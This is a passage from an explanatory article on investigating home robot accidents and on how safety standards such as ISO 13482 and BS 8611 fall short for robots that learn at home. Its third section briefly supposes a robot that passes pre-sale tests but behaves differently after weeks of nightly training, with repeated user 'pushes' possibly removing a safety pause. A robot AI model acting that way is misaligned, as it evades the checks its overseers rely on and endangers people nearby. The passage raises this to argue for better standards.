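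They point out that aviation investigators keep their work separate from decisions about blame so that people will speak openly. This would be harder in a home. If the owner knows that the neighbour could use her answers to sue her, she may not mention the pushes. But if the investigators keep her answers confidential, the neighbour may never learn why the robot hit him. One solution would be to protect what people tell the investigators while giving the injured person access to the robot's records.

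### Safety standards for home robots

Technical standards could specify which records makers keep and which tests they run, but the existing ones are poorly suited to robots that learn at home. ISO 13482, the main international standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014 and covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not toys or medical robots. According to Winfield and colleagues, the hazards it lists include wrong autonomous decisions and people's failure to notice a robot. A British guide from 2016, BS 8611, adds 20 ethical hazards, including deception and loss of privacy, but it offers guidance rather than requirements.

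Both documents predate the vision-language-action models in the newest household robots. A robot could pass every test before sale and behave differently after three weeks of nightly training. A useful standard would also have to cover the learning process, for example by requiring the maker to show that no number of pushes can remove a safety pause.

Research on humanoids hasn't filled the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards had not kept up with the technology. Most of the studies focused on physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or ethics.

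Cutting the power usually makes a machine safer, but a two-legged robot can then fall on whoever is next to it, a risk that a standard for wheeled robots can largely ignore. The EU's machinery rules require an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, which is hard to achieve with a heavy humanoid beside a toddler. By 2025, the International Organization for Standardization had begun work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively, but it was planned for industrial robots and so would not directly cover a humanoid in a home.
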